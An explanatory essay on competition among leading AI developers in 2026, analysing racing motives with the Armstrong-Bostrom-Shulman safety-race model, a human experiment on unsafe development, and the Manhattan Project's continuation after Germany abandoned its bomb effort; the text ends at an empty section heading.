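# The race between leading AI developers, and whether scientific motives change its risks

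## Who is racing, and which motives are in question

The race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a contest among a few companies, most of them American, to build AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Unusually for a commercial contest, several of the people leading it think the contest itself is dangerous. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI endorsed slowing down. By 8 October, three of the four companies had announced new products, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*.

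Developers do not agree on what AGI means. OpenAI defines it as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building AGI, takes this wording as a sign of what the companies are after. A system that could prove any theorem but could not do an accountant's job would not meet this definition. The wording can matter a good deal to investors. Amazon put $50 billion into OpenAI in early 2026, and $35 billion of it depended on OpenAI either going public or reaching AGI, according to *Race to a Trillion*, an April 2026 newsletter article by AI Central.

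The companies racing are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Their competition is also a race to the extent that each developer gains by being earlier than its rivals and can save time by taking less care. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that AI companies may be in a perpetual race, in which each tries to stay ahead of the others and there is no finish line. That seems a fair description of 2026, because no leading developer has defined what winning would mean, and the company with the best test scores need not be the one with the most revenue or the most users.

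### The leaders in late 2026

In late November 2026 Anthropic was narrowly ahead. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, combines many test results into a single score, which the developers themselves cite. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first with 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) placed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon third, with 61. Anthropic leads only when Fable 5.2 runs at its maximum effort setting. At the next setting down, the top of the table is a tie at 62, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The order also depends on the test. GPT-6.2 Astra came first in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa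 and colleagues, 2026), which used 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law and biology.

These positions change within weeks. Until June 2026, only Anthropic and OpenAI had a model above 50 on the Artificial Analysis index. By mid-July, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), Meta, SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, still often called xAI) and two Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and Z.AI, had joined them, but Google had not. At the start of September, Google's best model ranked tenth, and Fortune (2026) reported doubts in the industry about whether the company could catch up. But by November a Google model held the top position, which Fable 5.2 took from it that month.

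Long leads have been rare. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, led for about a year on a separate capability index kept by the research group Epoch AI. The second-longest lead on that index, in data running to mid-2026, lasted a little over three months.

Revenue has shifted about as fast. OpenAI's 2025 revenue was nearly three times Anthropic's, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO*. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in about $17 billion and OpenAI about $10 billion, and Anthropic's stock market debut that November valued it at $1.8 trillion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public*. The revenue comparison is rough because the two companies calculate annualized revenue differently.

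### What being first might bring

The most obvious prize is revenue. AGI as OpenAI defines it could replace workers one for one, and wages make up a large share of the world economy, which is around $100 trillion a year. Keep the Future Human estimates that capturing even a fraction of this would bring in trillions of dollars annually. That is a critic's estimate, but the sums investors have committed make little sense unless they expect returns on that scale.

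An early lead can also help a company stay ahead. Askell and colleagues explain that the first company in a market wins customers who then find it costly to switch, and gets scarce inputs before anyone else does. In AI, those inputs are specialized chips, data and the few people who know how to train the largest models. Researchers like to work where the best models are, so a company that falls behind risks losing the people it would need to recover.

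Another motive is influence. Rivals are more likely to copy a leading developer's safety practices, and governments are more likely to write them into law. The leader also decides, at least for a while, who may use the strongest systems and for what. This influence can matter more than revenue to people who distrust the other developers.

None of these advantages is certain. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that latecomers do better in many industries, because they can learn from the pioneer's research and see which products people want before spending much. The quick turnover of 2026 suggests that followers in AI can catch up too. If being first brings little advantage, the pressure to cut corners is weak. Their analysis explicitly addresses the more pessimistic case, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage.

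Recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing part of the research that produces the next, stronger AI, could make that advantage much larger. Suppose one developer's models speed up its research more than its rivals' models speed up theirs. Its next model would arrive sooner and speed up research further, so a three-month gap in capability might widen, whereas today such gaps tend to close. At the extreme, the second-best system would be years behind the best, measured by the earlier pace of progress, and the leader could use its position to undermine competitors or seize resources. Whether this would happen is disputed. The feedback might be weak, or rivals might get the same speed-up a few weeks later. But if a developer thinks this is likely, it has a reason to care very much about a small lead now. Anthropic's published timeline puts recursive self-improvement in early 2027.

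### Why a race can raise the risk

Care takes time, because a developer has to test a model, look for ways people could misuse it, study failures it does not understand, and be willing to hold the model back if the results are bad. OpenAI cancelled the planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in the fall of 2026 after deciding that the model did not meet its safety standards, according to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap*. Competition therefore does not remove care altogether, but it does make care harder to sustain, because a rival may pull ahead during any week of delay.

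Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, describe how this can go wrong. Suppose several companies are building similar systems, and each would rather finish first than second, and second than third. If one company shifts effort from safety to speed, its expected place improves and everyone else's gets worse, which gives the others a reason to do the same. Every company would have preferred that none of them cut safety work, because once they all have, their relative positions are roughly the same as before but their systems are riskier.

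Companies often get stuck in this way, and the public frequently benefits. In a price war, for instance, the sellers all lose and customers pay less. Competition over safety is different because much of the damage falls on people who never bought the product. A car with faulty brakes endangers pedestrians as well as its driver. In older industries such as pharmaceuticals, the law makes companies bear much of that cost, because regulators can refuse approval and victims can sue. Askell and colleagues think this is the most likely reason drug companies do not race to the bottom on safety, even though they also want to reach the market early. They judged that AI companies faced weaker pressures of this kind.

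Lawsuits would be of little use for the worst outcomes, because no court can collect more than a company owns. Some of the risks from AI are shared hazards, meaning that a disaster would harm everyone, whichever developer caused it. A developer that gains a month by skipping a test keeps whatever it earns in that month, but if the skipped test leads to a catastrophe, it bears only a small part of the total loss. A shared hazard also weakens the reward for being careful, because a developer that spends an extra half year on testing is still exposed to the risks of a rival's less tested system.

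Connor Martin, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations and former US Treasury official, writes that the leading companies face a kind of prisoner's dilemma. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, he says neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. He adds that the stock market also discourages slowing down, since investors punish delay. AI shares fell in the week of the September appeals.

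### Five motives

That argument requires only that each company prefers to be ahead, not that any of them is greedy. People can want to be ahead for quite different reasons, five of which recur in the history of dangerous technologies.

The curiosity motive is wanting to know how something works, or whether it can be done, regardless of who finds out. For example, a researcher might train a small network to see whether it discovers the rules of arithmetic by itself, and would be just as happy to read the answer in somebody else's paper. *Keep the Future Human* says curiosity was the main force in AI research until around the start of the 2020s, when large companies turned the field towards engineering and products.

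The priority motive is the desire to make a discovery first and get the credit for it. For example, a team that hears another laboratory is close to the same result might work through the weekend to submit its paper first.

A third motive is money or power. For example, a company might release a model in October because its rival's is due in November and large customers are about to sign contracts. A general who wants AGI before a foreign army has it also has this motive, if he is after the advantage itself.

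People may also race to help others. For example, a founder whose parent died of a disease might build AI in the hope of curing it sooner.

The last motive is to prevent someone worse from winning. A developer might be content if nobody built AGI for fifty years, but build it anyway because it expects that a reckless company or a hostile state otherwise would. This motive is unusual because it depends entirely on beliefs about others, so it should disappear if the rival drops out.

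Most developers have several of these motives at once, and outsiders can rarely tell which one decides a given case. Companies have a strong incentive to talk about cures and say less about market share, while critics are tempted to do the opposite. Keep the Future Human says that the companies are really chasing power over who gets to use AGI. That is an inference about what they leave unsaid, and it may well be right but is hard to check. A developer's actions when its professed motive conflicts with keeping its place in the race are better evidence than its own statements or its critics' inferences.

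The phrase "scientific motive" covers both curiosity and the desire to be first, which can lead scientists to act in opposite ways. Someone who is merely curious loses nothing when a rival finds the answer first, so she can share her data, wait for a safer method, or let someone else do the experiment. Someone who wants the credit gets almost none for coming second, so he has reason to hurry and keep his methods secret. The same scientist often has both motives. Curiosity is not always the safer one, because sometimes the only way to find out whether something can be built is to build it.

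Askell and colleagues analyse companies as if they cared only about profit. They do not believe this is true, but treat it as something like a worst case because they think other motives will generally favour responsible development and "will rarely push against it". That is plausible for their example, the wish to benefit people, but much less obvious for the wish for credit or the fear that someone worse will win.

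### Three justifications for racing

People who take part in a race that they consider dangerous usually defend it in one or more of three ways.

1. It will happen anyway: if a technology is possible then somebody will sooner or later build it, so one developer's refusal changes only who that somebody is.
2. Better us than them: since someone is going to be first, it should be the developer with the most care or the best intentions.
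3. Delay costs lives: each year without the medicines and other advances that AGI could bring is a year in which people die who might have lived.

Martin finds the first of these throughout the AI industry, which he says has a "collective fatalism" about invention. All three are older than AI. Physicists relied on versions of them when they built nuclear weapons. The weapons programmes, whose records are now largely open, included people motivated by curiosity, ambition, patriotism and fear of Hitler. Biologists have raced for credit with far less at stake. Today's AI companies began with different purposes, some scientific and some protective, but now compete for the same customers and chips. If motives matter much, people who came for knowledge or safety should have behaved differently from those who came for money or power when speed and care conflicted. Did they, or did the race lead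 them all to act in much the same way?

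## A simple model of a race, and an experiment that tests it

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model that represents motives and competition as separate numbers, so the effect of each can be studied by changing one at a time. The paper began as a technical report of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, and appeared in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016. Later researchers have extended the model and disputed some of its results, but it remains a simple way to see why a careful team might skip safety precautions.

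### The rules of the model

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, which stands for its talent, money and other resources. Each then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so every precaution slows the team down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first.

Chance doesn't affect who wins, but it does affect the outcome afterwards. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for every team. Only the winner's safety level affects this risk, because no other team gets to switch on an AI.

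A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who builds the AI, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) interprets the values in between as percentages, so a team with e = 0.4 regards a rival's victory as 40% as bad as a disaster.

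Enmity is how bad a team thinks losing to a rival would be, divided by how bad it thinks a disaster would be. It can be high between people who like each other, if losing would harm them a great deal. The worse a team expects the disaster to be, the lower its enmity. If a founder thinks losing to a rival would be a tenth as bad as a disaster, her enmity is 0.1, however much she dislikes him. A founder who sincerely expects a failure to kill everyone ought to have low enmity, unless she thinks the rival's success would be almost as terrible. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) treats the harm from a disaster as a separate quantity, which can be far larger than the benefit of winning.

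### Two teams that know each other's strength

The model has two teams whose capabilities are public knowledge, and D is the difference between their capabilities. Capability and safety use the same scale, so if D = 0.2, the leader could take a fifth of all possible precautions and still tie with a trailing team that took none.

The result follows from the laggard's choice. If the leader picks safety s, the laggard can win only by going just below s − D. Its AI would then work with probability s − D, and since a safe win is worth 1, that is also what winning is worth to it. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s and the laggard gets 1 − e from that success, so staying behind is worth (1 − e)s. The laggard therefore overtakes when

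s − D > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > D/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it goes up to this limit and stops:

s = D/e, or s = 1 if D/e is more than 1.

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for the same reason, which is that at this safety level the second team's gain from winning does not make up for the extra risk. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) also derives it, as a limiting case of a more general model. It also gives the second team's safety level, which is 1 − e times the leader's. At these levels the two teams' scores are equal, so the leader would fall behind if it took any further precaution.

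With a lead of 0.2, the formula gives these results:

| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (s) | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 or less | 1 | none |

In the middle row, the leader's safety is 0.5. The laggard can win with safety just under 0.3, which is worth almost 0.3 to it. Staying behind is worth 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3, so it gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader were slightly more careful and chose 0.6, the laggard could win with just under 0.4, while staying behind would be worth 0.36. It would overtake, and the risk of disaster would rise from 50% to 60%. Partial restraint by the leader therefore lets a less careful team win, which is what people who say "better us than them" fear.

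Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, which obscures whose enmity matters. In the derivation, the leader's risk depends on the laggard's enmity and not on her own. A leader who would be delighted to see another team succeed still takes a 50% risk if the team behind her has an enmity of 0.4.

She has one option that a more ambitious leader would refuse, which is to commit openly to full safety before the laggard chooses. The laggard can then win with a safety level of almost 0.8, and the risk falls to about 20%. Because she does not care who wins, she prefers this to winning with a 50% risk. Armstrong and colleagues do not discuss this case, but it follows from their payoffs. The commitment works only if the laggard believes her, since a laggard that expects her to rejoin the race will keep its safety low.

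The size of the lead matters as much as enmity does. With an enmity of 0.4, a lead of 0.4 removes the risk entirely, while a lead of 0.05 leaves it at 87.5%. In this model, low enmity keeps the risk low only if one team is clearly ahead. With an enmity of 0.1 and a lead of 0.01, for example, the risk is still 90%.

### How many teams, and how much they know

To calculate average risks, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. The larger μ is, the more the race depends on capability and the less a team can gain by skimping on precautions.

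Armstrong and colleagues also vary what the teams know. In one version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They thought this was close to the state of AI research at the time, when people knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. A team that lowers its safety, s, by a tiny amount, x, raises its chance of winning by x/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se, so the gain is xse/μ. The loss is the extra risk in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is x/n if there are n teams. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en). More teams and more enmity both lower safety, in the same proportion.

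Alternatively, each team may know only its own capability, or all teams may know every team's capability. The following averages come from putting numbers into the published formulas.

| Teams | Enmity | μ | Risk if teams know nothing | Risk if each knows its own capability | Risk if all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
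| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Going from two teams to five raises the risk in all of these cases. But it can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. At μ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five. Only weak teams gamble under these conditions, and a weak team is less likely to win when five teams compete. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a newer model in which risk also rises when more firms share the same resources, because each firm puts more of its share into speed.

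Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that, in every row of the table, the race is safest when teams know neither their own ability nor their rivals'. A team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is just behind, gains a reason to gamble. The researchers suggest that teams might sometimes do better to keep their abilities secret, but note that secrecy makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

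Emery-Xu and colleagues think this advice depends on an unrealistic assumption, that the team with the higher score always wins. Under that assumption, they argue, the smallest cut in safety can decide the race, whereas real research involves luck. In their plain-language summary, they note that leading AI laboratories regularly published their results and kept investing in safety, contrary to what the original model predicts. They replace the certain win with a probability and call the strength of the link between score and victory "decisiveness". At a decisiveness of 5, a team with a lead of 0.2 in its score wins 73% of the time. At 10, this rises to 88%.

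This changes the result a good deal. When decisiveness is low, cutting corners is hardly worth the danger, so no team does it. At moderate levels, the race is safer if rivals know each other's capabilities, because teams that learn they are far behind stop cutting corners. Openness becomes more dangerous than secrecy only when a small lead nearly settles the race. In the main numerical example, where enmity is 0.9, the switch comes at a decisiveness of about 6.

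They take an example from the late 1950s, when the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. The United States rushed to build its own. When it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 and the Soviets had 4. Better information might have prevented that rush, although one historical case cannot show that the mathematics is right.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests are dangerous too, the overall risk rises, because each side bears the burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit. This version of the model seems closer to AI, where companies in second or third place also release powerful systems.

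A race may be more dangerous when one team trails than when the teams are tied. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe model a race in which technical knowledge grows over time and teams can wait to deploy a technology until they understand it better. A laggard with little chance of winning usually waits, but a capable laggard that strongly dislikes the leader may deploy early because taking a risk is its only way to win. In that case, the danger falls if the laggard catches up. The simpler formula doesn't capture this effect because it assumes that a smaller lead always means more risk.

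AI developers in 2026 know roughly where their rivals stand from public releases and test scores, but not what those rivals have kept private. The lead also changes hands so often that a small advantage seems to matter little. If Emery-Xu and colleagues are right, openness should reduce the risk under these conditions. Recursive self-improvement could reverse this effect, since a small lead might then decide the race.

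### Motives as levels of enmity

The five motives can be compared by how much enmity, e, they produce. Pure curiosity and the simple wish to see a disease cured both keep e close to 0. The priority motive makes it high, because a rival's success can make years of work lose their value. The effect of money depends on the market, because companies that can share customers have less to fear from each other than companies in a winner-take-all contest. Fear that someone worse will win can produce the highest values. Armstrong and colleagues mention that e could exceed 1 for teams that would rather have a disaster than see the other side win, but they leave this case out of their model.

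Calling the priority motive "high enmity" is problematic because few scientists would say that being beaten to a discovery is nearly as bad as a global catastrophe. An ambitious scientist has high enmity only if the disaster he has in mind is limited or he does not quite believe in it. But he can still be dangerous in a close race without high enmity.

Rules can also change enmity without changing developers' motives. Bova and colleagues study a windfall clause, in which every developer promises to give away part of any enormous profits. Suppose two developers have a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, as in the earlier example. They pledge half their winnings, and they value each dollar they give away at 80% of a dollar they keep. By the paper's formula, their enmity falls to about 0.22 for the purpose of choosing safety, and the risk drops from 50% to 10%. Enmity falls because each developer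 has less to lose by coming second, even if both want profit as much as before.

### When success is worth something even in a disaster

Enmity captures only how a team feels about its rivals, but a scientifically motivated researcher may also be glad to have made something work, even if the consequences are terrible. To illustrate this, the following extension, which does not come from Armstrong and colleagues, gives the winner a value d if its AI causes a disaster, instead of the original model's 0. A safe win is still worth 1.

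A winner with safety s now gets s + (1 − s)d. The laggard, if it overtakes with a safety level of s − D, gets

(s − D) + (1 − s + D)d,

while staying behind is still worth (1 − e)s. Setting the two equal and collecting the terms with s gives

s(e − d) = D(1 − d) − d,

and so, as long as e is larger than d,

s = [D(1 − d) − d] / (e − d).

With D = 0.2, e = 0.4 and d = 0.1, the formula gives the leader a safety level of 0.08/0.3, or about 0.27, compared with 0.50 without the extra value. A prize worth only a tenth of a safe win therefore raises the risk from 50% to about 73%. The formula has a cap at 1 and a floor at D. Safety cannot fall below D because a laggard with no precautions would only draw level with a leader at s = D. In this example, the leader's safety already reaches the floor of 0.2 at d = 0.12, the same level as with total enmity.

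The effect depends on who gets the extra value. Suppose a disaster also satisfies the losing team's curiosity, because everyone learns that the technology can be built. Both teams then get d after a disaster, and the same steps give s = D(1 − d)/e, which is 0.45, so safety barely changes. In this model, wanting to know whether the technology can be built therefore lowers safety much less than wanting to be the one who builds it.

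Whether d can be above 0 depends on the disaster. Human extinction would leave nobody to enjoy the achievement, so the extension fits accidents that the researchers expect to survive, or cases in which they give the consequences little thought. Emery-Xu and colleagues make a related change by letting some governments care less about a disaster than others. Overall safety falls, partly because a careful government also cuts corners when it faces a careless one.

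### People playing the race for money

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied how people behave in a race of this general kind. They recruited participants online, put them in pairs and asked each to act for a company competing for "technological supremacy". Their main analysis covers 338 people. The game builds on the theoretical model in *To regulate or not* (2019). Unlike in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, players choose repeatedly, they see their rival's last choice, and each faces their own risk.

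In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps. Unsafe development also paid more. If both players made the same choice, they earned 1 unit each for safe development or 2 each for unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 units and the safe player 0.6. After the fifth round and each later one, the race had a 20% chance of ending. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, and players who tied split the prize.

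The winner, but not the loser, then risked a setback that would wipe out everything he or she had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90%, depending on the group. With a 60% maximum, a winner who had played unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% risk.

The researchers registered two main predictions before collecting the data, and both failed. They expected less unsafe play with a 90% maximum than with a 60% maximum, but the share of unsafe choices was 56% in both groups. They also expected participants' taste for risk to matter, but it did not predict unsafe play. They had measured it beforehand by letting each participant choose one of six gambles.

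The researchers added the 10% group later, after seeing some of the results. Unsafe choices rose to 64% in that group. The difference was significant in a direct comparison, so people did not ignore the danger entirely. But this group played at a different time and came from a different mix of countries. South Africans were 67 of its 97 members, compared with 24 of 105 in the 60% group. Once the researchers took nationality and other factors into account, the differences between the groups were no longer significant.

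The result they focused on most came from exploratory analysis, meaning that they looked for it after the predictions had failed. In one version, the odds that a player chose unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. Players need not have been acting out of fear or anger, because copying the rival was good strategy. With a 60% maximum, a player who always chose safe against a rival who always chose unsafe could expect about 5 units, while matching the rival brought about 27. Against a rival who always chose safe, matching brought 59 units and not matching brought about 49.

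The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who were behind chose unsafe more often, but the clearest estimate applies to rounds after both players had chosen safe, and it is only just significant (p = 0.048). It is not significant when the analysis leaves out each player's first move. For players who had just chosen unsafe, the estimates are in the opposite direction. Even the influence of the rival's last move is weaker in the type of analysis the researchers had registered in advance, where it narrowly misses significance. All the factors together explain only a small part of why players chose as they did.

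Still, the experiment makes it plausible that an ordinary reward for being ahead can be enough to produce corner-cutting. Its participants were strangers playing for a prize worth £2, not scientists with a discovery to protect or founders afraid of a particular rival. More than half of their choices were unsafe, even where two players who always chose unsafe would each expect less than half of what two safe players would get. It is uncertain how much of the corner-cutting the competition caused, because nobody played the same game without a rival.

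This is harder to apply to AI laboratories, because a setback in the game hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas AI brings shared hazards, which *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models. Laboratories might take more risk than the players did, because most of the harm would fall on others, or less, because many people who would gamble with their own £2 would refuse to gamble with a stranger's life. At a 90% maximum, the game also made it attractive to lose on purpose because the loser was always safe, but coming second would not make a laboratory safe.

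Laboratories also have months to decide, staff who can object and a reputation to lose. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), which gave the same game to several language models, says that the game does not fully represent a real AI company. The experiment also did not vary motives. Everyone played for the same money, and no one could earn credit for a discovery or learn anything from winning. Structural biology offers a better test of the priority motive, because scientists there have raced each other to publish the same protein structures with their careers at stake.

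## The atomic bomb, 1939 to 1945: a race against a rival that had stopped

The United States kept developing the atomic bomb after Germany had dropped out of the race. Many of the scientists had joined the American programme because they feared a German bomb. By June 1942 Germany had decided against a full effort, and that August the United States formally established the Manhattan Project, its programme to build the bomb. The work continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the first bomb was tested in New Mexico that July.

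### Why physicists feared a German bomb

In late 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered that uranium nuclei can split when neutrons strike them. This process, called fission, releases a great deal of energy and more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. If this chain reaction runs fast enough, it causes an explosion. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for six years.

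Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, worked out in February 1939 that fission might produce a bomb. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he recalled trying to ignore the idea because he did not believe scientists should make such weapons. But he worried that German scientists would have fewer scruples. When Germany invaded Poland that September, he decided the Allies needed a bomb too. He hoped the threat of retaliation in kind would deter Hitler, so that nobody would ever use it.

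Szilard had the same fear. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein prepared a letter, which Einstein signed, warning President Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs. Their suspicions about Germany were correct at the time. Reed (2020), in *Piles of piles*, traces the German programme to April 1939, when two groups of scientists independently wrote to the authorities about nuclear energy. One group told the War Office that it could lead to very powerful explosives. By the end of September, when the American government still had no programme, the German Army had a research plan and had recruited Werner Heisenberg, a leading theoretical physicist.

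According to *Between Pacifism and Nuclear Energy (1930-1955)* (2007), American interest in a bomb became serious only in 1941, after Einstein's 1939 letter and several other events. One was a memorandum of spring 1940 in which Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, explained how a bomb could work. Roosevelt approved an atomic programme in October 1941. Einstein later said that he would not have lifted a finger if he had known that the Germans would fail to build a bomb.

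### Germany decides against a full effort

A bomb needs material that can sustain a very fast chain reaction, and by 1940 physicists knew of two possible ways to get it. They could separate out uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium, or they could build a reactor, then called a pile, to turn ordinary uranium into plutonium. Either method would require far more resources than a university laboratory had.

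German researchers lost ground in January 1941, when the physicist Walther Bothe wrongly concluded that graphite was unsuitable for a nuclear reactor. They turned to heavy water, which was hard to obtain. By the end of that year, the war in Russia was straining the German economy. As Reed recounts, in December 1941 the Army told the institutes working on uranium that the research could be justified only if it was certain to have an application in the foreseeable future. The Army then decided to cut its funding and give up control of the project.

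According to *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)*, Heisenberg's meeting in June 1942 with Albert Speer, the minister in charge of arms production, only confirmed what the authorities had already decided, although accounts often date the decision to that meeting. Heisenberg thought a bomb was possible in principle but would take many years. Speer offered to support a small reactor project as a possible source of electricity, according to *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016).

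Research continued after that, but on a small scale. German groups built about 20 experimental piles, and none achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. Enrico Fermi's pile in Chicago achieved one on 2 December 1942.

*How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) argues that Germany never had a bomb programme to stop. They say its scientists were studying nuclear power and never properly understood how a bomb would work. The German project cost an estimated 10 million marks and the Manhattan Project $2 billion. Popp and colleagues estimate that a mark was about as great a burden on the German economy as a dollar was on the American one, so the German effort would have been about a two-hundredth of the size. On that basis, the electricity for a single American uranium plant, at nearly $8 million, cost about four-fifths as much as the whole German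 project.

Mark Walker, the leading historian of the subject, thinks the German scientists worked as hard as they could with the resources they had. Popp and colleagues sharply disagree. But what the Allies had to fear was the industrial effort a bomb required, and neither side thinks Germany attempted it.

### What the Allies knew, and when

American fear of a German bomb peaked in the summer of 1942, just after Germany had decided against building one. In June, Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory where Fermi worked, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943. He had seen no intelligence on the German programme, but assumed that German physicists were as capable as his colleagues and had started earlier. The assumption was cautious, and it also supported his case for spending more on his own project.

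By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress. The British had a spy in German scientific publishing, they could follow Heisenberg's movements easily, and they saw no sign of factories. General Leslie Groves, who commanded the Manhattan Project, agreed in January 1944 that a German atomic attack was unlikely, but said that he could not treat this as final while reports of German uranium stocks remained unexplained. It is difficult to prove that a secret project does not exist, and underestimating the German programme would have had far worse consequences for Groves than overestimating it.

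Other leaders were becoming less worried about the race. In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race with the enemy. When he briefed some of them again in June, he spoke of the race in the past tense. The Manhattan Project's workforce peaked around this time, at about 125,000.

The strongest evidence came in November 1944 from Alsos, an intelligence mission that followed the Allied armies into Europe to look for German nuclear work. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, studied captured documents from Strasbourg and concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to have one in any reasonable time. Groves wanted more proof and got it in the spring of 1945, as the Allies seized the remaining German materials and scientists.

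### Rotblat leaves and his colleagues stay

Rotblat came to Los Alamos, the secret New Mexico laboratory where scientists designed the bombs, early in 1944 and left before the end of the year. He explained why in *Leaving the bomb project* (Rotblat, 1985), an essay for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. In March 1944 he heard Groves remark over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies and were losing thousands of people a day fighting Germany. He also talked with the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who foresaw a nuclear arms race between East and West. And the work was taking the Americans so long, even with all their resources, that he found it hard to believe Germany would build a bomb first.

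When Rotblat learned that the Germans had abandoned their project, he asked to go home. Security officers produced a thick file accusing him of planning to pass secrets to the Soviets. He showed that much of it was invented, but they still told him not to discuss his reasons for leaving. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. He was the only scientist to leave wartime Los Alamos on moral grounds, according to OSTI's *Joseph Rotblat*, a US government history.

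Rotblat also tried to explain why others did not follow him. Colleagues who had joined mainly because of Germany most often gave scientific curiosity as their reason for staying. They wanted to find out whether their calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Some believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should stop, but feared for their careers if they said so. Rotblat thought these groups together were a minority, and that most scientists at Los Alamos had no moral qualms and were content to let others decide what to do with their work.

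His account of the curious colleagues shows how curiosity can keep a race going after the rival has stopped. By late 1944 no other team was close to testing a bomb, so the only way to find out within a few years whether one would work was to finish building it.

This account is one man's memory, published 40 years later, after he had spent much of his life campaigning against nuclear weapons. Once he had announced that he was leaving, he could not ask his colleagues about their motives, so he relied on conversations from before then and from long afterwards. People who stayed may also have found it easier to admit to curiosity than to ambition or indifference.

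Parts of Rotblat's own story are also uncertain. In *The physicist who fought war and cancer* (2025), Brown calls the circumstances of his departure "far more complicated than the moralistic account" of 1985, though no less noble. Rotblat's wife was trapped in occupied Poland, and the official explanation for his leaving was that he was worried about her. James Chadwick, who led the British team, also saw clear advantages in having him back in Liverpool. Martin Underwood's *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) reports that Rotblat's papers contradict parts of his account.

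He was, however, fairly consistent about why he left. Shortly before his death in 2005 he exchanged emails with a writer for The New York Review of Books, who reported that he left because of the news about Germany, and that Groves's remark had shocked him but had not made him leave. In the National Security Archive interview he said he had realised soon after arriving that his fear of a German bomb was groundless. Although he was the one scientist who acted on the evidence, he stayed, unhappily, for most of a year in case the Germans found a shortcut.

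### Finding new reasons

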